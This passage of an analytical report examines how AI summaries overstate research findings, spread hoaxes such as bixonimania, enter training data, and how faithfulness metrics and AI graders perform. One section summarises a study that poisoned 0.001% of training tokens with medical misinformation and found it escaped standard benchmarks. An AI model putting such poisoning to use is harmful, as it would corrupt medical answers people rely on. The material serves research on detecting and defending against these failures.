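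It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the chatbots' searches returned the whole preprint or only the abstract or a blog post. If a chatbot had the whole preprint, leaving out "made up" was about as serious an omission as a summary can make. If it had only the abstract or a blog post, it may have accurately summarized a bad source. The hoax is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots repeat unreliable pages than that they omit warnings in the text they retrieve.

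The claim reached a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*, in November 2024. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) described 250 patients at an Indian hospital with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes, which is a real and common complaint. In their discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the preprint about the supposed trial.

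The article doesn't show whether AI was to blame. The researchers might have asked a chatbot for references, or found the preprint with an ordinary search and read only the abstract. The idea would have fit their results, because patients with darker skin around the eyes reported more screen time.

The preprint's abstract suggested that blue light was a cause of bixonimania, while Banchhor and colleagues wrote only "linked to", so the claim about blue light became more cautious. A test for exaggerated wording would therefore have missed the problem, which was that the disease itself had moved from an unreviewed preprint into a peer-reviewed article. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that this made the chatbots more inclined to treat bixonimania as real. That is plausible, though she gave no figures from before and after the citation.

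*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it, and *Nature*'s report appeared about a week later. On 10 April, Preprints.org withdrew the preprint about the trial (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years.

Unlike most false claims, bixonimania had no accurate accounts to contradict it, so every search for the name led back to the hoax. A writer who found an exaggerated summary of the dulaglutide trial could easily come across a more careful version in the journal article, the FDA's documents or one of the many news stories. But most research gets far less attention than dulaglutide did. If the only plain-language account of an obscure study is a bad AI summary, a writer who doesn't read the paper has nothing to compare it with.

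### Does repetition make the errors worse?

Researchers can rarely track a claim from page to page on the web, so they simulate its spread with *rewriting chains*, in which each AI output becomes the input for the next rewrite.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film script extracts. In one news article, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1 8B translated it into Thai and back. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 in the article. By the fiftieth, the bus was getting $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it, and by the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

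The researchers measured this drift by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each version into separate facts and check them against the original. The loss depended mostly on the language. On news articles, Llama lost accuracy four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. In the hardest test, two models passed each article through French, Thai, Chinese and German and back to English. Nearly all of the loss occurred in the first ten rounds (50 translations), after which the original supported only 5.4% of the facts in the text. After 100 rounds, it supported 4%.

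This scoring method checks only the facts that remain in the text, so a version that dropped half the facts and kept the rest correct would still score well. It is therefore a poor measure of how often research summaries omit doses, time limits and null results, which is one of their main problems.

Web writers are more likely to ask a chatbot to reword an article than to translate a study into Thai and back. Mohamed and colleagues also tested rewording, by having models rephrase 30 news articles in English 100 times in succession. Factual accuracy fell more steadily than in the translation chains and was still falling at the end. It fell most in chains that mixed three models, which is a little worrying because copying on the web would also involve different models. But these were small models with seven to nine billion parameters, much weaker than the ones most people use in late 2026,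 and none of the texts were scientific.

Belem and colleagues ran shorter chains on more relevant material. Each model paraphrased a sentence, then paraphrased its own paraphrase, and so on for five rounds. The researchers compared every version with the original.

For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty happened in the first rewrite, and the rates then levelled off. In radiology, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share of sentences that had become less certain stayed roughly flat for every model, so the errors became more one-sided as the chain grew longer.

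If every rewrite had an independent 20% chance of strengthening a sentence, and no later rewrite undid the change, the share of strengthened sentences after five rounds would be 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67%. The actual share rose only from 20% to 40%, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

Some rewrites may put the doubt back. A model that changes "may reflect" to "reflects" in one round could write "probably reflects" in the next. The table shows what would happen if 28% of the strengthened sentences returned to their original level of certainty in each round. The 28% was chosen to reproduce the 40%, not measured.

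| Share of sentences more certain than the original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% risk each round, no reversals | 20% | 36% | 49% | 59% | 67% |
| 20% risk each round, 28% of changes reversed | 20% | 30% | 36% | 39% | 40% |

Alternatively, the risk may fall after the first rewrite, because the sentence is then in the model's preferred wording and the model is less likely to change it. In that case, about 7% of the remaining sentences would have to become more certain in each later round for the share to reach 40%. Longer chains of rewrites could help distinguish the two explanations. With reversals at this rate, the share would never exceed about 42%, but if no rewrite ever restored the doubt, it would keep rising slowly.

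Reversals might also explain why science levelled off. Sentences can keep changing while the line stays flat, as long as about as many move away from the original level of certainty as return to it. Belem and colleagues suggest that radiology may have kept climbing partly because its sentences contain more hedges, which a model can weaken gradually over several rounds.

### What the instructions do to a chain

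The difference between science and radiology may also come partly from the prompts, since only the science prompt prohibited copying phrases. A model that has to replace every phrase will probably make most of its changes to hedges on the first attempt, while one that can keep the original wording can alter it a little at a time. Researchers would have to run both sets of sentences through the same prompt to find out how much this matters.

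Mohamed and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by giving Llama three different translation prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second, their standard prompt, asked it to preserve all of the meaning, and the third told it not to add, omit or modify any details. Llama preserved more of the original as the prompts became stricter.

Temperature also affected accuracy. At a setting very close to 0, accuracy in the French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed the same, whereas at 1 it kept falling. This is probably because, at a very low temperature, the model soon produces a text that it translates into French and back without any change. Later rounds then add no new errors, but the errors from the first two rounds remain.

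All of these results therefore describe a model together with a particular set of instructions. Someone who runs a health website is probably more likely to ask a chatbot for 600 words on screens and tired eyes, and might paste in an article or two, than to tell it to preserve every detail. Other people copy and paste a summary unchanged, which adds no new errors however many times they do it. Nobody knows how common each kind of copying is, or how many rewrites a typical claim goes through.

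These chains also have no human baseline. Belem and colleagues point out that earlier research tracked how certainty changed from papers to press releases to news, but did not have people repeatedly rewrite the same sentence under fixed instructions. Five journalists rewriting a sentence in turn might do better than Claude Haiku 4.5 or considerably worse.

The chain experiments also haven't tested scope, which could behave quite differently from certainty. A model can put a "may" back into a sentence because scientific prose often has one, but it can restore "through 26 weeks" or "aged 10 to 17" only if it looks up the trial or has memorized those details from training. The assumption of no reversals is therefore much more realistic for details like these. If each rewrite had a 20% chance of dropping the age range of the dulaglutide trial, and no writer went back to the paper, about two-thirds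 of the versions would have lost it after five rewrites.

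## Do AI summaries change the models trained after them?

AI summaries of research almost certainly reach the training data of later models, and experiments show that models can learn false statements from such data. It is much less clear whether the summaries make later models overstate findings. Visokay and colleagues write that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones, but they measured how much of the web contains AI text (about 24% of pages), not how that text affects models.

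### From web page to training data

A health blog might publish LLaMA's sentence describing dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option". A model would train on that page only if a crawler collected it and it passed a check for duplicates and a quality filter.

Crawlers such as Common Crawl's collect pages without checking whether they are accurate. *It's All Training* (2026) notes that some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training data. This could make the collected text less accurate, because if a journal blocks crawlers and a blog describing one of its trials doesn't, a crawler may collect only the blog's version.

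Developers then remove duplicates, typically by looking for pages that share many of the same strings of words. This step would remove most word-for-word copies of the blog post but keep most of 20 AI rewrites that were each worded differently. If 20 sites reprint the journal's abstract exactly, the training data may keep only one copy. Removing duplicates could therefore shift the balance from the abstract towards paraphrases of it, although this is an inference from the method, not a measured effect.

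The quality filter is probably the step that a fluent but inaccurate summary passes most easily. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) used a Portuguese collection of about 120 billion tokens in which every page has two scores from 0 to 5, one for educational value and one for science and technology content. The classifiers that assigned these scores were trained on 120,000 pages marked by GPT-4o. The study counted a page as high quality if either score was above 2.5. Such classifiers score the text of a page without checking it against the trial it describes. A clear, informative post about diabetes treatment would probably score well whether or not it mentioned the 26 weeks.

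In the last step, the model learns to predict the words of every remaining page, including the blog post. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) counted mentions of medical terms in The Pile, a popular open collection of training text. Most were in PubMed abstracts and papers, with a significant share in web pages from Common Crawl, according to the paper's supplement. A model trained on The Pile would therefore often encounter the researchers' wording as well as the web's. But ordinary training doesn't identify one as the source of the other, or indicate which is more reliable when they differ.

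### When developers rewrite the web themselves

Some developers have an LLM rewrite web pages before training on them. This could affect findings more widely than the AI summaries that happen to be in the training data, because the LLM also rewrites pages that people wrote carefully.

The aim is to get more good training text from a limited supply. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompts for producing clear, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, and others for turning a page into questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested different prompts, models and source texts, then used the best combination to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

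AI rewrites of web pages can be much shorter than the originals. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rewrote web documents as Wikipedia-style articles that averaged 708 tokens, while documents in the source collection averaged 1,243. Part of the difference comes from a cap of 1,024 tokens on each rewrite. Both the length limit and the instruction to sound like an encyclopedia are likely to remove some of a research finding's qualifications. In tests by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain.

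*Recycling the Web* (2025) goes further by letting the model change what a page says. Its method, REWIRE, rewrites low-quality pages as training text, and models trained on the result did better on average across 22 tasks. The researchers warn that any synthetic data can add hallucinations, and that theirs is especially at risk because the model may alter the content. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which generalised 89 of 100 medical abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's test. That test used different instructions, and most web pages don't report trials, so the 89% rate doesn't apply to REWIRE. It is still a reason for caution about using the model to rewrite medical pages.

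*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* used a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, to rewrite each document in four styles. The researchers then trained a model on the rewrites together with the 10 billion tokens of original text. The mixture totaled about 30 billion tokens, roughly two-thirds of them synthetic.

Developers can check rewrites against their sources. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for making post-training data, the examples that teach a model how to answer users. A second LLM compares each generated answer with the passage it came from, lists the supported and unsupported claims, and scores the answer from 0 to 1. By default, the tool rejects answers that score below 0.7. *CuratorKIT* recommends using a different, preferably stronger, model as the judge, because models score their own output too generously.

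This is the right kind of check, but its threshold may be too low for research findings. If the score matched the share of supported claims, an answer with four accurate claims and one exaggerated one would score 0.8 and pass. The judge would also have to count a missing "may" as an error to catch that kind of exaggeration. Running the check on hundreds of billions of tokens would take a lot of compute, which is probably why filters that read only the page are attractive.

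### Model collapse in the simplest case

The best-known worry about training on AI text is *model collapse*. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) defines it as a process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

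The simplest example needs no language model. Take *M* random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², which measures its spread. Fit a new bell curve to those numbers, draw *M* numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The *maximum likelihood* method picks the curve that makes the observed numbers most probable, and estimates the variance as

*s*² = (1/*M*) Σ (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)²

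where *x̄* is the average of the sample. A sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true one, so this estimate is slightly too small. Its expected value is (1 − 1/*M*)σ². After *n* rounds, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/*M*)<sup>*n*</sup> σ²

With 100 numbers per round, about 90% of the variance is left after ten rounds, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Extreme values disappear first because a narrower curve rarely produces them.

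Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* makes the estimate right on average, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. An estimate that was equally likely to be 50% too high or 50% too low would be right on average, but one error of each kind would leave 1.5 × 0.5, or 75%, of the original variance.

Model collapse is slow when the samples are large. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) shows that a bell curve's spread takes roughly as many rounds of training to vanish as there are samples in each round. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so this version of collapse is not a near-term concern. But the number of rounds before a word is forgotten is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so a qualification that appears on only a handful of pages can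 disappear much sooner than a common word.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it first on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church builders, the first model continued with muddled sentences about church architecture. By the fifth generation, the continuation described something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

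### Keeping the original text

Most of the alarming results assume that each model's output replaces the data before it, but on the web, new pages are mostly added to the old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting real test stories when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed as good or improved when the new stories were added to the old.

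They also proved a version of this for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round's data replace the previous round's, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first. If all the data accumulate, round *i* adds at most about 1/*i*² as much error as the first round did, so the total stays below about 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds there are. Having more data isn't enough by itself to limit the error. If each round uses a larger set of purely synthetic data, round *i* adds about 1/*i* as much error as the first, and the total after 100 rounds is about 5 times the first round's error and still growing.

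Even with accumulation, the models in a test with pictures of faces stopped producing details like glasses, though they kept the main differences between people, such as gender.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that public discussion has exaggerated the danger. In 28 papers, they found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting. In a 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' language-model experiment, the error rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, which counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation study, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that study. But all four co-authors agree with Shumailov and colleagues that the threat to rare cases is real.

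Later work has examined which conditions lead to collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that collapse depends on whether a model gets information, directly or through others, from an unstable source. A model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that produced the data had stable sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, so increasing scale alone may not prevent it.

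### Losing rare cases is not the same as overstating

None of this shows that models will become more confident about science. Model collapse, like the drift that Riis analysed, removes whatever is rare. Doubt isn't always rare, so model collapse won't necessarily remove it.

Suppose that 30% of sentences about a type of finding use "may reduce" and 70% use "reduces". If each model copies these proportions with only random error, and its output replaces the old text, one wording will eventually disappear. In the simple case that Shumailov and colleagues analyse, a wording's chance of surviving equals its original share. So "reduces" would be the only wording left 70% of the time, but in the other 30% every claim would be hedged. In a field where most authors hedge, model collapse would usually make the writing more cautious.

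Collapse can still broaden a finding if the rare information that gets lost is a limit on that finding. If only a few pages mention that the dulaglutide trial had no patients under 10, a later model might lose that fact and describe the drug as a treatment for children in general. Models could overgeneralise in this way without any bias toward bold claims.

A consistent preference would have a different effect. The table shows how the share of hedged sentences in the training text would change if each new model learned how often hedges appear in that text, then dropped a fifth of them when it wrote. It assumes that the share starts at 30% and that each model publishes as much text as there was to begin with. The numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

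| What each new model learns from | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 3% | Almost 0% |
| The original text plus all AI text so far | 20% | 13% |
| Half original text, half the previous model's | 25% | 25% |

Accumulation only slows this loss, even though it keeps the error bounded in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof. The proof concerns random errors, which partly cancel when a model trains on many batches at once. Errors in the same direction keep adding up, and the original text becomes a shrinking share of the total. The loss stops growing only if that share stays fixed, and even then some of it is permanent.

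The reply to model collapse is a good one, but it doesn't address the recirculation view, in which the danger comes from the one-sided rewriting that Peters and Chin-Yee, and Belem and colleagues, measured. However, the illustration leaves out the further training that developers give models after they have learned from the web. If human raters' preferences make models sound confident, as Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, the hedges in web text may matter much less than the table implies.

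### What models learn from false medical text

Alber and colleagues tested directly whether false claims in training data affect a model by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce harmful medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions.

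The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical LLMs. This is perhaps the more worrying result, because developers use tests like these to judge their training data. If the tests can't detect deliberate falsehoods, they are unlikely to detect missing hedges. Alber and colleagues did flag 91.9% of the harmful passages in the models' output by checking it against a database of known medical relationships.

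That remedy would be less useful for exaggerated findings. A database might record that dulaglutide treats type 2 diabetes, and LLaMA's sentence would match that record even though it omits the dose and the 26-week period.

The experiment's text also differed from ordinary web text in ways that probably made the effect larger. The false articles were all deliberately wrong and concentrated on a few medical topics, while AI summaries are mostly close to the truth and cover all kinds of topics. The models were small, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters. The study shows that a tiny amount of false text can change a model's answers about a topic, but it doesn't show that slightly overstated text would do the same.

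### A phrase that models did learn

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, is an example of an error passing from published text into models. A Russian chemist noticed it in November 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, which Springer Nature retracted in 2024. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen articles used the phrase, many of them with authors in Iran. When it appeared in another paper, Elsevier at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

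Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two unrelated accidents. Software that digitised papers from the 1950s read across two columns, joining "vegetative" on the left to "electron microscopy" on the right. Decades later, the phrase turned up in English captions and abstracts by Iranian researchers, probably because they meant "scanning electron microscopy", a very common technique, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

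Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them extracts from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

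This case is better evidence that models learn errors in training than bixonimania, which chatbots may have found by searching the web. It shows that an error can get through crawling and filtering and persist across several generations of models, but not that one model learned an error another model made. The original mistakes came from a scanner and a translation, and GPT-3 dates from 2020, when there was hardly any AI text online. Some of the later papers may have picked up the phrase from an AI writing tool, which would put the error back into text that newer models could train on, but nobody has established that for a particular paper.

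Completing an extract from a paper is also an easy test to fail, because the model may have memorised the passage. The same model might never use the phrase if a researcher asked it how to photograph bacteria.

The researchers could trace this error only because the phrase is so odd. A developer could search the training data for "vegetative electron microscopy" and delete every page that contains it, though this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. A search like this can't find summaries that dropped a "may" from the original finding, because the omission leaves no distinctive phrase to search for.

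### Can models learn to keep caveats?

Some evidence suggests that models pick up expressions of doubt from their training text. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 phrases such as "I'm sure it's" and "I think it's" to questions and found that models answered less accurately after the confident ones. They suggest that models may be imitating how people use these phrases rather than expressing how much the models themselves know. But the experiments changed only the prompts, so the link to training is a guess.

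*It's All Training* comes closer, because its researchers put the doubt into the training data themselves. They generated almost 80 billion tokens of text from about 58,700 articles, nearly all from Wikipedia. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because the researchers expected a model that saw only confident answers to learn to answer everything. The text also contained worked reasoning, with special symbols marking individual claims as certain or uncertain.

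They then asked the trained models about 500 Wikipedia topics and checked each stated fact against the article. This table compares answers that had more "certain" than "uncertain" symbols with answers that had more "uncertain" ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Facts supported, mostly certain | Facts supported, mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 321 million | 35% | 25% |
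| 594 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 50% | 41% |

The three larger models learned to use the symbols with some accuracy. Their output also contained 15% to 20% fewer facts when they were uncertain. On 600 topics that were not in its training data, the largest model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on ordinary web text. That web text probably covered many of the topics, so the second model had less need to decline.

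If models learn to express doubt from text that contains it, they might learn less of it from text that leaves it out. This seems likely, but the study didn't test it. The study's symbols also mark what the model itself knows about a topic, which is different from the doubt a researcher expresses about a finding. A model could learn to admit ignorance about an obscure village and still write that a drug "reduces" heart attacks when the trial only suggested that it does.

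### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained models on AI summaries of research and then measured the scope or certainty of what the models wrote. A university group could run this experiment at the scale Alber and colleagues used, training 1.3-billion-parameter models on about 31 billion tokens each.

Researchers could take several hundred thousand papers and prepare three versions of each: the original abstract, an ordinary AI summary, and an AI summary that someone had corrected to restore the missing limits and hedges. They would then train otherwise identical models on the same general text plus one of the three versions. The corrected summaries are needed because AI summaries also differ from abstracts in length and style, which could also affect the models. If the models trained on ordinary and corrected summaries differed, the distortions would be the most likely cause.

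The models would then need two tests of how they report findings. In the first, they would summarise papers that none of them had seen. If a model overstated more here, it would have learned a general habit. In the second, they would answer questions about papers in their training data, without access to the text. If a model overstated only in this test, it would have absorbed particular exaggerated claims, which is a smaller problem and easier to fix by giving it the source.

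It would also help to vary the share of AI summaries in the training data. A model trained only on AI summaries would probably reproduce some of their patterns, but developers need to know what happens when the summaries make up 1% or 10% of the science in the data. Finally, the researchers should give every model the same further training with human feedback and repeat the tests. If the differences disappeared, developers would have little reason to worry about the summaries already on the web and more reason to examine what their raters reward.

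## How to test whether a summary is faithful

No automatic test catches every way a summary can distort a finding. Developers designed most of these tests to catch invented facts, and the tests often miss a lost "may" or a missing time limit. People can check summaries more carefully, but they disagree with one another, and nobody can read all 178,105 summaries that Lyu and Ke generated.

Researchers mostly use four kinds of test, and a made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose a paper's conclusion is "the drug may reduce blood sugar in some teenagers over 26 weeks", and an AI summary reads "the drug reduces blood sugar in teenagers". The summary has dropped the hedge "may", the word "some" and the 26-week time limit.

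### Counting shared words

ROUGE, the traditional measure, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, usually one a person wrote. Precision is the share of the summary's words that also appear in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary.

If the reference repeats the paper's sentence and the software treats "reduce" and "reduces" as the same word, all seven words of the AI summary match, so its precision is 100%. Its recall is 58%, because it contains only 7 of the reference's 12 words.

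The low recall reflects the missing limits, but ROUGE would penalise a missing "the" as much as a missing "may". The sentence "the drug may raise blood sugar in some teenagers over 26 weeks" would score 92% on both measures, even though it reverses the paper's finding. A clumsy but faithful paraphrase, "this medicine possibly lowered glucose for certain adolescents during half a year", would score zero.

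According to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), an early large study of AI summaries found that ROUGE scores don't track faithfulness. Using ROUGE to compare a summary with its source instead of a reference summary wouldn't help much, because it would give lower scores to people who use their own words. In Lyu and Ke's data, 86% of the two-word sequences in researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 74% to 82% in the models' summaries.

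### Checking whether the source implies the summary

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Researchers give it the source and a sentence from the summary, and count the sentence as supported if the probability is above a cut-off such as 50%.

The overstated sentence should fail, because "may reduce" does not imply "reduces". But even a perfect classifier can accept a summary that omits the scope of a finding. For example, it would accept "the drug reduced blood sugar", because "the drug reduced blood sugar over 26 weeks" implies it. It would also accept a summary that left out a null result, since the remaining sentences could all be true.

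Web pages are often too long for the HallOumi classifier, so Agnoli and colleagues divided them into overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens and accepted a sentence if any window supported it. This is a reasonable way to find support, but it accepts a sentence even when another window contains a warning that should count against it.

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested entailment scores on AI summaries of clinical trials. On 51 summaries that a person had also scored, the best of three entailment measures correlated only 0.30 with the human scores. The relationship was weakest for unsupported claims, the errors the classifier is supposed to find.

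Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested what raises automatic factuality scores. They took summaries with known errors and compared how the scores changed after people corrected the errors and after harmless edits such as paraphrasing. Some methods, including an entailment classifier called SummaC, reacted more to some of the harmless edits than to the correction. Adding random sentences from the source to a faulty summary also raised its score with most methods, often by as much as fixing the error did.

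The most reliable method in their tests was to have an LLM, GPT-4o-mini, rate the summary against the source. But the LLM sometimes relied on its training data instead of the source. When the source was an ordinary Wikipedia article, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the researchers used articles with false details, so that the unsupported summary was the true one, the rate rose to 3.1%. That is still low, but the same error could affect the grading of LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide. A grader whose training data covered the drug's approval might accept "safe" even though the abstract doesn't include that claim.

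### Splitting a summary into small claims

A long sentence can be partly right, so many tests break it up first. *FActScore* (2023) uses an LLM to split a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then checks each one against a source:

score = supported facts ÷ all facts

Checking every fact with a large model is expensive. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a smaller model, with 770 million parameters, trained on realistic errors that GPT-4 wrote. It was about as accurate as GPT-4 at checking claims and cost 400 times less to run.

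The overstated sentence might be split into two claims, "the drug reduces blood sugar" and "the drug works in teenagers". A strict checker would reject both for leaving out "may" and give a score of 0%, while a lenient one would accept both and give 100%. The score depends almost entirely on whether a missing "may" counts as an error, and many studies don't report which rule they used.

Splitting can also remove words the test needs. If the summary had faithfully said "may reduce", a careless splitter could shorten it to "reduces". The strict checker would then wrongly reject the summary, and the lenient one would accept both the faithful and overstated versions. *TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this with a prompt that rejects any small claim that has lost a "might", an "if" or a "some". But the prompt allows the claim to drop dates, locations and other details it calls non-essential, so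 "over 26 weeks" could easily disappear.

*CREDENCE* (2026) also has its splitter keep reporting verbs, so that a reported intention doesn't become a fact. But it splits "A because B" into A and B, which is a problem for science. Suppose a summary of an observational study says that patients' blood sugar fell because they took a drug. The splitter would produce "blood sugar fell" and "patients took the drug", which are both true, and the unsupported causal claim would never be checked.

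According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Research findings often break all three assumptions. The score also measures only precision, the share of a summary's facts that the source supports. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model can raise its score by writing fewer facts, so the score does not penalize a summary for omitting every side effect.

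### Asking which version sounds more certain

The fourth kind of test compares the summary directly with its source. Belem and colleagues use an LLM judge that lists the signs of certainty in each text before comparing them. They run every comparison twice, with the order of the texts reversed, because LLMs can favour a text for its position. If the judge picks the same text both times but with different strength, they use the weaker answer. If it picks a different text each time, they count the pair as a tie.

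The judge would almost certainly rate "reduces" as more certain than "may reduce". It might not flag the missing "some" or "26 weeks", because it only compares confidence.

Comparing two texts directly works better than scoring each one separately. Older certainty scorers built on BERT, a small language model from 2018, rate almost any confident sentence near the maximum, so a stronger sentence can barely score higher. One of them gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of the liver in a disease. Changing "suggested" to "strongly support" raised the score only to 0.999. Asking a small LLM for a score between 0 and 1 had much the same problem.

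*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) treats overclaiming as a separate type of error but notes the lack of a dedicated measure. It instead rates the certainty of each sentence in an answer from 1 to 6 and averages the ratings. Averaging hides isolated exaggerations. If one sentence in ten became two points more certain, the average would rise by only 0.2.

This is how the four tests would treat the overstated sentence if they worked as intended:

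| Test | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 100% precision, 58% recall | Which words change the meaning |
| Entailment | Not supported, because of "may" | Missing limits and null results |
| Small claims | 0% or 100%, depending on the checker | Omissions, and hedges or causes lost in splitting |
| Paired certainty | More certain than the source | Changes in scope, omissions |

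### How good are the graders?

Most of these tests now rely on an AI grader, so researchers compare a sample of its decisions with human ones.

| Grader | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues' certainty judge | 240 pairs of texts | Correlation with human consensus 0.47, against 0.34 for the average person |
| HallOumi, checking citations | 100 statements | Same answer as human coders on 81% |
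| SmoothScore's judge | 73 claims | Same score as an annotator on 56%, within one point on 93% |
| GPT-4.1, applying doctors' marking schemes | 3,000 graded responses | Agreement score (F1) of 0.71 with doctors, against 0.68 between doctors |

The results use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the graders, but they do show how much people disagree. In Belem and colleagues' study, 129 people each judged 20 pairs, and each pair received about 11 judgements. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.25. Agreement among ordinary readers may be lower, because participants first had to match the majority's answer on at least four of five practice examples.

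The judge can match the consensus better than the average person does, because the consensus averages out individual quirks. This makes it a reasonable tool for estimating how often a model changes certainty across hundreds of sentences, but much less useful for settling an argument about one. In the science tests, it gave contradictory answers for 7% to 18% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order of each pair.

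SmoothScore's judge has a similar problem. Its 56% is close to the human rate, since Singha Roy and colleagues' two human annotators gave the same score to only 58% of the claims. Better graders won't help much until people agree more closely about what each score means.

HallOumi's errors are mostly false alarms. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with the coders, the coder thought the page supported the statement but HallOumi labeled it unsupported. Each statement had only one coder, so nobody knows how often two coders would have agreed.

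### Correcting a measured rate

The correction for detectors of AI text also works for graders. It is usually written in terms of *sensitivity*, the share of true cases that a grader recognises, and *specificity*, the share of the other cases that it correctly rejects:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

HallOumi recognised 51 of the 67 statements that the coders thought were supported (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they thought were not (90.9%). It found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could check in the health audit, so the corrected figure is

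(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.380 ÷ 0.670 = 56.7%

The correction also gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. Before it, the 95% confidence interval was narrow, from 46.1% to 48.2%, because HallOumi had checked 12,175 statements. Afterwards it widened to between 45.3% and 68.6%, because only 100 of those statements had human labels. Checking more Overviews with HallOumi would hardly narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about 400 human labels.

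Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect grader tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. The certainty judge is a good illustration. Belem and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences in which other models had deliberately lowered, raised or kept the certainty. It caught 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases, but it also reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were supposed to be equally certain. That is a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of 87%. Applying those figures to three of the rates in the main study gives:

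| Task | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano, simplifying radiology sentences | 12.5% | 0% |
| gpt-5.4-nano, paraphrasing science | 37.5% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, news-style science | 75.3% | 76% |

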